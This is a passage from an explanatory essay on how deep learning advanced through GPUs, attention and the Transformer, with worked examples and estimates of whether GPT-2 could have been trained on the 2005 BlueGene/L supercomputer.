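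Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng (2009) of Stanford then moved this kind of training to graphics processors without changing the learning method. In *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, they reported speeds up to 70 times those of a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks.

A year later Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and colleagues (2010) dropped the trick. *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* describes plain networks trained by ordinary backpropagation, a method already available in the 1980s, but with up to 12 million weights and a graphics card. The researchers also stretched and rotated the training digits slightly on every pass, so that the network never trained on exactly the same image twice. The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits (0.35%),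 a record at the time.

Much of the improvement came from long training. The network made about 800 passes through the data. According to cybertronai, a software project that has repeated the experiment in a shortened form without a GPU, most of the fall in error from 1.6% to 0.35% came after the two-hundredth pass. Hardly anyone would have waited for that many passes on an ordinary processor of the time.

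The 2006 trick of learning from unlabelled data first turned out to be mostly unnecessary, at least where there were plenty of labelled examples. Details of method did matter, however. Hinton later gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed in the 1980s: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong kind of unit. The last two are faults of method, but correcting them takes only a few lines of code. Learning from unlabelled data first also came back in another form, since companies now train language models on raw text before they teach them to be useful.

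Digits are easy to recognise, so sceptics could reasonably doubt that the same approach would work on photographs. To find out, researchers needed far more labelled pictures. Fei-Fei Li's group began publishing ImageNet in 2009, after paying thousands of people online to sort photographs into categories. The contest based on it used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which checks every part of an image for the same small patterns. Yann LeCun had trained such a network by backpropagation in 1989. AlexNet had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards (GPUs) made for video games. It also used two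 newer techniques. Its units passed on positive values unchanged and turned negative ones into zero, which made training several times faster. Dropout switched off units at random during training, so that the network could not rely too heavily on any of them. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. Because the chips, the data and the techniques all changed at once, AlexNet's win can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

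### A network from 1989 with the methods of 2022

A smaller experiment does separate them, at least in part. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt LeCun's network of 1989, which read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 tiny images. Training had taken three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's laptop did it in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times faster. The original images appear to be lost, so he used shrunken digits from MNIST instead. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, against 102 in the original paper. He then changed one thing after another:

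| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| Design of 1989 | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error for training | 87 |
| And a modern rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| And training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| And dropout, with simpler units | 32 |
| Design of 1989 with 50,000 training images | 54 |
| All the modern methods with 50,000 images | 24 |

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and seven times as much data removed about a third. Together they removed 71%. On this evidence, LeCun's network needed more improvement in its methods than we would expect if old ideas had only been waiting for fast chips.

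But the better methods are hard to separate from more data and computing here. The biggest single improvement, from 72 errors to 43, came from shifting the images, which gets more examples out of the same data. The improved version also needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly twelve days instead of three on the 1989 workstation.

Karpathy argued that further progress would have needed a larger network, though he did not train one, because he had run out of easy improvements and many of the other inventions since 1989 help only in much larger models. He tried a miniature Transformer for images, about the size of LeCun's network, and it did worse than the old design. Even with all the knowledge of 2022, a researcher in 1989 would therefore soon have been stuck without a bigger computer. The network of Cireşan and colleagues supports his argument. It had over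 a thousand times as many weights and a far lower error rate, though it also learned from more and sharper images. These results do not settle the question for language, where a network with 9,760 weights could not even store a useful vocabulary.

### How much was luck with hardware?

Hooker calls the role of chips in this history the "hardware lottery", in which an idea can win because it suits the existing machines and software, even if a rival idea is better. Neural networks benefited because manufacturers had developed graphics processors for video games, which happen to need the same kind of arithmetic. LeCun (2019) also writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available tools have greatly influenced research on neural networks.

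Saphra and colleagues apply the idea to translation. In the 2000s chip makers could no longer shrink transistors without the chips running too hot, so they turned to processors that do many calculations at once, which favoured neural networks. In 2013 Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom used neural networks to revive a translation design from 1997, in which one network encodes a sentence and another produces the translation. Within a few years such systems were winning the annual translation contests.

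The theory explains the timing of success better than it explains which approach succeeds. Google's n-gram models also had hardware that suited them, thousands of ordinary processors with software called MapReduce to divide the counting among them, yet neural networks still surpassed them. Neural networks also did not strictly need graphics cards. When Bengio and colleagues split their network across a cluster, communication took only a fifteenth of the time, so more processors would have let them train a larger one. Those processors would have cost more money, and much of the benefit of graphics cards was that they lowered the price to something a university could afford.

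Researchers can also influence which chips get built. Saphra and colleagues advise them to design methods for chips that do not exist yet, since a promising method gives manufacturers a reason to build the chip. But this works best for ideas that are already popular, so it may well strengthen the dominant approach.

If computing power doubles every two years, Raina's 70-fold speedup from graphics cards saved about twelve years of waiting. But Intel, which sold the ordinary processors, argued in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010) that most such comparisons used badly written programs for its chips. When its engineers programmed both kinds of chip carefully, graphics cards were on average only 2.5 times faster across a range of common calculations, which would save less than three years. Intel had an obvious interest in a low figure, and its test did not include training a deep network.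 The true saving was probably between these two estimates, and it was growing because graphics processors were by then improving faster than ordinary ones.

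## How does the Transformer work, and what limit did it remove?

AlexNet suited graphics processors because it could process every part of an image at once, but the standard networks for language processed text one word at a time. The Transformer removed this restriction only for training, and it still generates text one token at a time.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries a summary of the text so far, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers called the hidden state. At each word it computes a new state from the old one and the word:

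hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the vector for word number t, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word, and f is a layer of units with the same weights at every step. For "the river bank", the network computes h₁ from "the", h₂ from h₁ and "river", and h₃ from h₂ and "bank". It can't start on h₃ until it has h₂. A text of 1,000 words therefore takes 1,000 steps, one after another, however many processors are available, and training then sends the error signal back through the same steps.

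Bengio's 2003 network did not have this problem, because each prediction was a separate calculation based on the last few words. But it could not use any earlier words, whereas a recurrent network can in principle carry information from the first word of a text to the last.

In practice the information tends to fade. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) illustrates this with a network whose state is a single number, multiplied by a weight w at every step. After t steps, the effect of the starting value has been multiplied by wᵗ. If w is 0.9, about 0.5% of the effect is left after 50 steps, and if w is 1.1, the effect has grown 117-fold. During training, the error signal shrinks or grows in the same way as it passes back through the steps. The network then either learns almost nothing about how distant words are related or makes wild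 changes to its weights. Capping the size of each change prevents the wild changes but not the fading.

LSTM was designed for the fading. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, gave the network memory cells that it updates by adding instead of multiplying:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

The content of the cell is sₜ, the possible new content is gₜ, and iₜ is the "input gate", a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step. While the gate is at 0, the content stays the same. A second gate controls when the rest of the network can use the content. In "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are missing", a cell could store the fact that "keys" is plural, keep it through "cabinet" and release it for "are". On artificial tasks, LSTM networks learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. But they compute their gates from their own output at the previous step,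 so they still have to process 1,000 words in 1,000 steps, one after another.

On ordinary text their memory was much shorter. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested trained LSTM language models by cutting off or shuffling the earlier text. Anything more than about 200 tokens back made little difference to the predictions. Beyond 50 tokens, word order hardly mattered, but replacing the words with random ones still made the predictions worse, so the models seem to have retained some rough information about the topic. The training texts had only one to two million tokens, and LSTMs with more data may have done better.

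### Working around the steps

Engineers could keep a graphics processor busier by training on many sentences at once. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes an LSTM translator that Google trained as twelve copies, each working on 128 sentence pairs at a time. But longer texts take up more memory, so fewer fit on a chip together, and the method helps least with the texts that take the most steps to process.

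Google also put each layer of the network on its own GPU, so the second layer could start on the first word while the first layer moved on to the second word. Translation benefits from reading a sentence in both directions, since a word's meaning may depend on a later one. But a layer that reads both ways has to finish the whole sentence before the next layer can start. If every layer had done so, only two GPUs could have worked in parallel, so Google made only one layer read both ways.

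Better programming helped too. Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016), in *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, sped up recurrent networks about tenfold over a simple implementation, at a time when some took weeks or months to train. Networks like LSTM still had to compute their steps one after another, but Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, showed that a simpler, linear kind of recurrence can avoid this.

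### Attention in 2014

In the two-network translators of the time, one recurrent network read the English sentence and another wrote the French. The first passed the second only a single vector, which was the same length for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was why long sentences were translated badly.

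They kept the reading network's state at every word instead of only the last one. Before writing each French word, their system does the following:

1. It scores every English word with a small network, which takes the current state of the writing network and the stored state for that English word.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with the same exponential formula, known as softmax, that Bengio's network of 2003 used for its probabilities.
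3. It takes the average of the stored states with these weights, and uses the result to choose the French word.

The system learns the scores along with everything else, by training on translated sentences that don't mark which words correspond. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put most of the weight on "Area" first, then on "Economic", then on "European".

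When the systems were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and to 28.5 after about ten days of training instead of five. On one long sentence, the system without attention began well but then turned "based on his status as a health care worker" into the French for "based on his state of health", while the system with attention translated the phrase correctly. An established phrase-based translator still scored higher, at 33.3, mostly because the neural system had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the neural system was slightly ahead, 36.2 to 35.6, although the phrase-based system had also learned from 418 million more words of text.

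Attention requires the system to compute a weight for every pair of an English and a French word. Two 20-word sentences need 400 weights, and two 1,000-word texts would need a million. Bahdanau and colleagues considered this much computation acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but thought it might rule out other uses. Their system also kept both recurrent networks, so it still read and wrote in order.

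### Queries, keys and values

Jakob Uszkoreit of Google proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention, according to the contributions note in Vaswani and colleagues' paper. The Transformer uses self-attention, in which the words of a sentence draw information directly from one another.

The learned vector for each token has 512 numbers in the smaller model of 2017. The network multiplies it by three learned tables of weights, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. To find out how much "bank" should draw on "river", it multiplies the query of "bank" by the key of "river", number by number, and adds up the results (the dot product). The value of "river" is the information that "bank" receives. For all tokens together, the formula is:

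Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. Softmax works on each row separately.

In a simple example, the text is "the river bank" and every vector has two numbers. The first number in each value vector stands for money and the second for water, though single numbers in a real network rarely have such a clear meaning.

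| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| bank | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |

The query of "bank" is (2, 1). Its dot product with the key of "the" is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, with "river" it is 4, and with "bank" it is 2. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 2.83 and 1.41. Their exponentials are 2.03, 16.92 and 4.11, and dividing each by the sum, 23.06, gives weights of 0.09, 0.73 and 0.18. The weighted average of the three values is 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 4) + 0.18 × (2, 2), or about (0.4, 3.3). This result is nearly all water, although the value of "bank" was split evenly between money and water.

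The division by √d matters more for longer vectors. The dot product of two vectors of 64 random numbers is typically about 8 in size, and without the division, a score 8 higher than another would get almost 3,000 times its weight. Nearly all the weight would then go to one token, and small changes to the network would hardly affect the result, so the network would learn very slowly.

### Masking

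A language model must not use the word that it is supposed to predict. The Transformer therefore sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the example, the weights become:

| Token | Weight on "the" | Weight on "river" | Weight on "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| bank | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Each row uses only the text up to that point, so the network can learn to predict "river" from the first row and "bank" from the second in the same calculation. A text of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 such predictions to learn from at once. This works because the whole text already exists during training. When the model generates text, it has to produce each token before it can predict the next. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential as a future goal.

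The 2017 translation model used masking only in the decoder, the half that produces the translation. The encoder, which processes the source sentence, can use words in both directions. This helps with a sentence like "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", where "river" clarifies the earlier word "bank". Uszkoreit (2017) used that example in *Transformer*, the post announcing the design on Google's research blog. The decoder also draws on the source sentence through attention to the encoder's output, much as in the 2014 system. Later language models such as GPT-2 kept only the masked decoder.

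### The rest of the layer

One set of weights produces only one average, but interpreting a word may require its subject for one purpose and a nearby adjective for another. The Transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values. The 2017 model had eight heads with 64 numbers each, which took about as much computation as one head with 512. A single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 heads were also slightly worse than eight.

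Without a mask, attention does not depend on word order, so "dog bites man" would give the same results as "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position signal to each token's vector. The signal is made of sine and cosine waves, some of which change quickly from one position to the next and some very slowly. Together they identify the position, much as the hands of a clock identify the time. Letting the network learn a vector for each position worked equally well.

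After attention, the Transformer applies an ordinary two-layer network, called the feed-forward layer, to each token separately. This network expands the token's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, as AlexNet's units did, and reduces the result to 512 again. It processes the information that attention has moved between tokens, and it holds about two-thirds of the weights in each layer of the reading half.

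The network adds each part's output to that part's input instead of replacing the input. If the vector for "bank" was (1, 1) before the attention step above, it is now (1.4, 4.3). These residual connections give the error signal a direct path back through many layers, as LSTM's memory cells did through many words. After each addition, the network rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range. Google's LSTM translator already depended on residual connections. Wu and colleagues found that LSTM layers stacked without them worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight.

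The 2017 Transformer repeated this layer six times in each half. Its design came partly from theory and partly from testing many variants. Leaving out dropout, which AlexNet had also used, lowered the score by 1.2 BLEU, more than using a single attention head did.

### What changed for the hardware

The table below compares the two designs for a text of n tokens and vectors of d numbers. The last two rows assume that d is 512 and omit constant factors.

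| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must happen in order | grows with n | does not grow with n |
| Longest path between two tokens | grows with n | one step |
| Operations | n × d² | n² × d |
| Operations for 50 tokens | 13 million | 1.3 million |
| Operations for 5,000 tokens | 1.3 billion | 13 billion |

Attention takes less computation than recurrence for short texts and more for long ones, because doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs. The saving on short texts is smaller than the operation count suggests, because the count leaves out the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values. For single sentences, the pairs added little computation. In *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), Jonas Gehring and colleagues reported that using attention in five layers instead of one slowed the training of their translator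 by only 4%. The pairs added much more computation for long documents, and Vaswani and colleagues already suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens.

The first row of the table matters most for graphics processors. A Transformer layer uses the same weights for every token, so a program can put the vectors of 1,000 tokens into one large matrix and multiply it by the weights. The processor divides this work among thousands of small arithmetic units and can use each weight it fetches from memory for all 1,000 tokens. An LSTM can use each of its recurrent weights for only one token of the text before it has to wait for the result. It also splits its work into many small multiplications, as *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (2018) explains. Six LSTM layers need 1,005 sequential steps for this text even if they overlap perfectly, while six Transformer layers need six steps,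 each with a handful of very large multiplications.

The shorter path between tokens was supposed to be a second advantage, because a signal that passes through fewer steps should fade less, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested translation systems and found that Transformers were no better than recurrent networks at making a verb agree with a distant subject, but clearly better at choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word like "bank". Sentences may be too short for an LSTM's memory to be much of a handicap, and the test did not cover whole documents. Still, at least for translation, the Transformer's success probably had less to do with long memory than people first thought.

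### The results of 2017

The smaller model of Vaswani and colleagues took twelve hours to train. These are the results for the larger model and its two main rivals, with the hardware and computation for English–French:

| System | English–German (BLEU) | English–French (BLEU) | Hardware | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 96 GPUs, 6 days | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
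| Gehring's convolutional system | 25.2 | 40.5 | 8 GPUs, 37 days | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 8 GPUs, 3.5 days | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The Transformer took 28 GPU-days to train, about a twentieth of the 576 that Google's system needed. Measured in arithmetic operations, the difference was only about sixfold, because the Transformer ran on newer chips that were more than three times as fast. The figures for Google's system leave out about three days of further training that contributed to its score.

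On English–German, the Transformer scored two points above even the best ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. The English–French result is less certain because the paper gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. At 41.0, the Transformer would beat every other individual model but not the best ensembles.

These scores were not due only to the new design, since the team had also improved the training methods. When Chen, Firat and colleagues applied the newer techniques to a recurrent translator in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), it outperformed the Transformer on both language pairs. Some of the Transformer's inventors also worked on that study. A hybrid of the two designs did better still. So in 2018 it was reasonable to think that recurrent networks could keep up in translation quality.

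Even so, virtually all systems in the main translation contest of 2018 used the Transformer, according to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Facebook's team, which won the English–German task, trained a Transformer nearly five times faster by using less precise arithmetic, and later increased its training data to hundreds of millions of sentences. Faster training lets researchers try more ideas and use more data, and a comparison on a fixed set of sentences does not measure those benefits.

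### What the paper did not claim

Vaswani and colleagues wrote mainly about translation, but they also tested the Transformer on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Trained on only 40,000 sentences, it came close to the best specialised parsers, which the team took as a sign that the design would work for other tasks. They planned to try it on images, audio and video. They did not mention general intelligence, and they did not train a model to continue ordinary text, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 two years later. They noted that bigger models did better, but their biggest had 213 million weights, and they gave no formula for predicting how well a model a thousand times larger would do.

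Uszkoreit's announcement was only a little bolder, calling the Transformer particularly well suited to understanding language and inviting readers to train their own. Neither text mentions that a model might pick up a task from a few examples in its input, as GPT-3 later did. Even with hindsight, this ability is hard to see in the design. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, an essay that outlines how one could get from simple word counts to the Transformer, concedes that nothing at small scale makes the ability obvious.

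## Could a Transformer language model have been built in the 2000s?

Nothing in the Transformer's design depends on the chips of 2017. It is a list of additions, multiplications and exponentials, and a mathematician could have written it down in 1990. But most of the ideas in it, and its closest relatives, were only a few years old when Vaswani and colleagues published it:

| Part or precursor | Date | Purpose |
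|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1980s | Works out how to adjust each weight |
| Fast weights | 1991 | Let a network store new information while it reads |
| Learned word vectors | 2003 | Let a model treat similar words alike |
| Dropout | 2012 | Stops a network from relying on a few units |
| Attention | 2014 | Lets a translator draw on any word of the source |
| Adam | 2014 | Sets a separate step size for each weight in training |
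| Tokens made from parts of words | 2015 | Cover rare words with a limited vocabulary |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Carry the error signal through many layers |
| Layer normalisation | 2016 | Keeps the numbers in each layer in a steady range |
| Attention within one sentence | 2016 | Lets words draw on one another directly |
| Convolutional translators | 2016–2017 | Process all positions in a sentence at once |

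A researcher in 2005 knew about backpropagation and word vectors, and could have known about fast weights. Everything else in the table came between 2012 and 2017.

### Fast weights

Fast weights are the best argument that the Transformer could have come much earlier. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later co-invented LSTM, described a pair of networks. The first learns slowly, in the usual way, and changes the second network's weights with each new input. These "fast" weights work as a short-term memory. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this method is nearly the same calculation as attention without the softmax step.

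The slow network turns each token into a key and a value, as a Transformer does. It adds their product to the fast weights, and a query then retrieves information from them:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Wₜqₜ

Here vₜkₜᵀ is a table of every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. In the earlier example, "the river bank", "river" has the key (2, 0) and the value (0, 4), so its table has the rows (0, 0) and (8, 0). "Bank" has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 2), which gives the rows (2, 0) and (2, 0). The value of "the" is zero, so it adds nothing. The fast weights are the sum of these tables, with the rows (2, 0) and (10, 0). Multiplying them by the query of "bank", (2, 1), gives (4, 20).

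Attention without softmax computes the same answer differently. It uses the raw scores of 1, 4 and 2 as weights, which gives 1 × (0, 0) + 4 × (0, 4) + 2 × (2, 2) = (4, 20). Dividing by the total score of 7 gives about (0.6, 2.9), which is mostly water, like the softmax result of (0.4, 3.3).

The networks of the 1990s did not divide by the total, and they used the input itself as the query. They also lacked the softmax, which matters more. A table of fast weights has a fixed size, and if each key has 64 numbers, the table can hold at most 64 values before looking up one also brings back parts of others. The Transformer avoids this by keeping every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. Schlag and colleagues eased the problem with a rule that looks up what the memory already returns for a key and then stores only a correction.

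Schmidhuber has an interest in showing that he was early, but the algebra is simple enough for anyone to check. The algebra is weaker evidence about what people could have built at the time. Vaswani and colleagues did not cite fast weights, and Schlag and colleagues trace the connection with attention back only to 2016, when attention was already well known from translation. The idea was available in 1991, but researchers then had little reason to pick it out from hundreds of others.

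### Several groups were close by 2016

Until 2016, attention was nearly always added to a recurrent network. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, used it without one. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the first sentence says that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning. Matching "awake" with "cannot sleep" is enough to show that "Bob is awake" follows, and matching "sunny" with "thunder and lightning" is enough to show that "It is sunny outside" contradicts it. The program therefore does not have to summarise the whole sentence in one vector.

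The program matched words across the two sentences by attention, compared each matched pair with a small network and added up the results. It was right 86.3% of the time with 382,000 weights. The best rival program, based on an LSTM, was equally accurate but used 3.4 million weights. The smaller program could also process all the words at once.

An optional extra step, in which the words of each sentence first drew on one another, raised the accuracy to 86.8%. This step was close to the self-attention of 2017, but cruder. It used the same function for both words in a pair, so before the softmax, and apart from an adjustment for distance, the score from "dog" to "bites" was the same as the score from "bites" to "dog". The Transformer removed that restriction by using separate queries and keys. The earlier program also only classified sentences, and it made so little use of word order that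 it could not distinguish a band playing to its fans from a band watching its fans play. One of its four authors, Uszkoreit, later proposed the Transformer.

Other teams were trying to replace recurrence with convolutions. ByteNet, from DeepMind, and the Extended Neural GPU, from Google, appeared in 2016, and Gehring's team at Facebook published its translation model about a month before the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues described all three as attempts to reduce the number of steps that must happen in order. The number of operations needed to connect two words grew in proportion to the distance between them in Gehring's system and with the logarithm of that distance in ByteNet, but was constant in the Transformer.

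The Transformer's appearance in 2017 therefore looks more like convergence among several groups than one team's breakthrough. The groups were less independent than their papers alone suggest, since Łukasz Kaiser worked on both the Extended Neural GPU and the Transformer, and Uszkoreit worked on both the attention model and the Transformer. But Facebook and DeepMind were separate, and they were working on the same problem because recurrent networks could not keep their graphics processors busy, a difficulty hardly anyone had in 2005.

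### Which parts were necessary?

Vaswani and colleagues tested many variants of their smaller model and found that some parts mattered little. The model scored 25.8 BLEU on their development set with six layers, 25.3 with four, and 23.7 with two. They did not test it without residual connections or layer normalisation. Google's LSTM layers had worked without residual connections up to a depth of four. If the same is true of Transformer layers, a team that didn't know about residual connections could still have built a decent translator. But GPT-2 has 48 layers, and a network that deep needs residual connections or something similar.

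Later models help show which parts of the original Transformer were necessary, because their designers have replaced most of them. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, which keeps attention and residual connections but uses a simpler kind of normalisation, a different signal for word positions and, for most of its weights, a newer training rule than Adam. The network needs something to do the job of each replaced part, but it does not have to be the particular invention from 2014 to 2016. Residual connections, which nanochat keeps, had a forerunner in the memory cells of LSTM.

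*You Could've Invented Transformers* imagines a route from word counts to the Transformer. The hardest step on it goes from convolutions that adjust their weights to the words in a small window to queries, keys and values, which cover the whole text. According to the essay, this step is not obvious, and the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error. The contributions note in Vaswani and colleagues' paper, which credits Niki Parmar with designing, tuning and evaluating "countless model variants", fits this account. Testing so many variants requires a computer that can finish a trial in hours.

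### How much computing power did the discovery take?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, added up the compute used to train every model in the Transformer paper, including the variants. The total was about 4 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), on hardware with a top speed of 85 trillion FLOP per second.

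Barnett's total is rough. Vaswani and colleagues used a different method, multiplying training time by the speed of the chips, which gives roughly 10²⁰ FLOP for the two large models and about twenty smaller ones. Neither figure includes failed experiments that the team left out of the paper, or the earlier research it built on. Barnett therefore treats his figure as a minimum for what the team used, but the discovery could have required less, because people with less computing power would have used it more sparingly.

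The team's machine, with eight graphics processors, would have been the third-fastest computer in the world in November 2005. TOP500 (2005) lists only two supercomputers with a higher peak speed, both built by IBM. BlueGene/L, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had a peak of 367 TFLOP/s, and a smaller copy at IBM's research centre had a peak of 115 TFLOP/s.

University groups had far less computing power. The 40 processors that trained Bengio's 2003 language model performed about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in three weeks. At that rate, Barnett's total would have taken almost 600 years, and training the smaller Transformer once would have taken nearly 50. A professor who thought of the Transformer could have tested only a tiny version, and because its advantage over LSTM is small at low compute, the test would probably have looked like a failure.

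Barnett also catalogued 36 improvements that the developers of Llama and DeepSeek, two recent families of open models, had adopted. About half of them could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Much of the later progress in methods therefore did not need the data centres of the 2020s, though it did need far more compute than most researchers had in 2005.

### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

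The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight has worked out how long BlueGene/L would have needed to train GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the training compute, and the estimates that Dynomight found range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The calculation uses 10²¹:

10²¹ FLOP ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

With the lowest estimate the answer would be 8 days, and with the highest 103.

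The speed of 280 TFLOP/s comes from Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of equations. Few programs run that fast. In June 2006 the US nuclear weapons agency announced a record for scientific software of 207 TFLOP/s, in a simulation of materials (NNSA, 2006). An earlier simulation sustained 101.5 TFLOP/s for seven hours, according to InternetNews' *BlueGene/L Reaches Another Teraflop High*. These speeds are 56% and 28% of the machine's peak, while large training runs on modern chips reach about 30% to 55%, according to figures that a reader posted under an essay by Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The two simulations are therefore a fair guide to the speed a well-written training program might have reached. At those speeds, the GPT-2 run lengthens to between 56 and 114 days. This correction and the calculations that follow are new estimates, not Dynomight's.

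Memory was tight on each node of BlueGene/L but not across the whole machine. It consisted of 65,536 of these small computers and had 32 terabytes of memory in total, or half a gigabyte per node, according to IBM's *The Evolution of the Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (2005). Training GPT-2 with Adam takes about 16 bytes for each of its 1.5 billion weights (the weight, its latest correction and two running averages), or 24 gigabytes in all. Programmers would therefore have had to split each copy of the model across many nodes. A group of 128 nodes has 64 gigabytes, which leaves 40 for the intermediate results, and the machine could be divided into 512 such groups.

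The groups would also have had to exchange their corrections after every batch of text. If each group processes one text of 1,024 tokens at a time, and each token takes six operations per weight as a rule of thumb, a batch for the whole machine takes 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about 23 seconds at 207 TFLOP/s. Each node then has to send and receive about 200 megabytes. *Overview of the IBM Blue Gene/P Project* (IBM Blue Gene team, 2008) reports that the network could move 2.1 gigabytes per second in and out of a node. Even at a tenth of that speed, the exchange would take about one second. Passing intermediate results within a group would take a few seconds more. The network would therefore have slowed training somewhat, but not enough to make it impractical.

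Someone would still have had to write the software for a machine with 131,072 processors, without any of the programming tools researchers now take for granted. Mistakes would have used a lot of machine time. If we guess that the experiments before a successful run take nine times as much computing as the run itself, GPT-2 would have occupied the machine for one and a half to three years. A team could have skipped most of those experiments only if it already knew what worked.

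BlueGene/L used 1,433 kilowatts during its benchmark, according to TOP500. At that rate, it would have used about 1.9 million kilowatt-hours over 56 days, costing about $115,000 at an assumed six cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity alone would have cost more than twice as much as the whole GPT-2 run in 2019, which Karpathy puts at $43,000. The machine itself would have cost far more. Dynomight's price of $290 million is probably too high, because InternetNews reported a $200 million contract for BlueGene/L and another supercomputer together. If BlueGene/L cost $100 million and lasted five years, two months of use would have cost over $3 million.

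### GPT-3, and GPT-2 with the methods of 2026

GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, some 300 times as much as GPT-2. Its weights and running averages take up less than three terabytes and would have fitted into BlueGene/L's memory. But training at the Linpack speed would have taken 35 years, so a team that started at the end of 2005 would have finished around 2040, two decades after OpenAI did.

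Better methods make it much more plausible that a smaller model could have been trained in the 2000s. In January 2026 Karpathy trained nanochat in about three hours, for about $73, on eight H100 chips, a type of data-centre GPU. It scored higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a collection of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The run took about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, close to Barnett's total for the experiments in the Transformer paper. BlueGene/L could have done this much arithmetic in two to five days.

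Even someone in 2005 who knew today's methods could not have achieved all of the saving. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold fall in cost since GPT-2 breaks down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from programs that make better use of the chips, and 8 from better training text. The learning methods are formulas that fit on a few sheets of paper, but the text would have been harder to reproduce, because nanochat learned from FineWeb-edu, a set of educational web pages selected with the help of a language model. Without the factor of 8, the same result takes about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

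The table gives training times on BlueGene/L at the speeds of the Linpack test and the two simulations. All are new estimates except the first figure for GPT-2.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | 280 TFLOP/s | 207 TFLOP/s | 101.5 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10²¹ | 41 days | 56 days | 114 days |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 35 years | 47 years | 97 years |
| nanochat | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 days | 2.4 days | 4.9 days |
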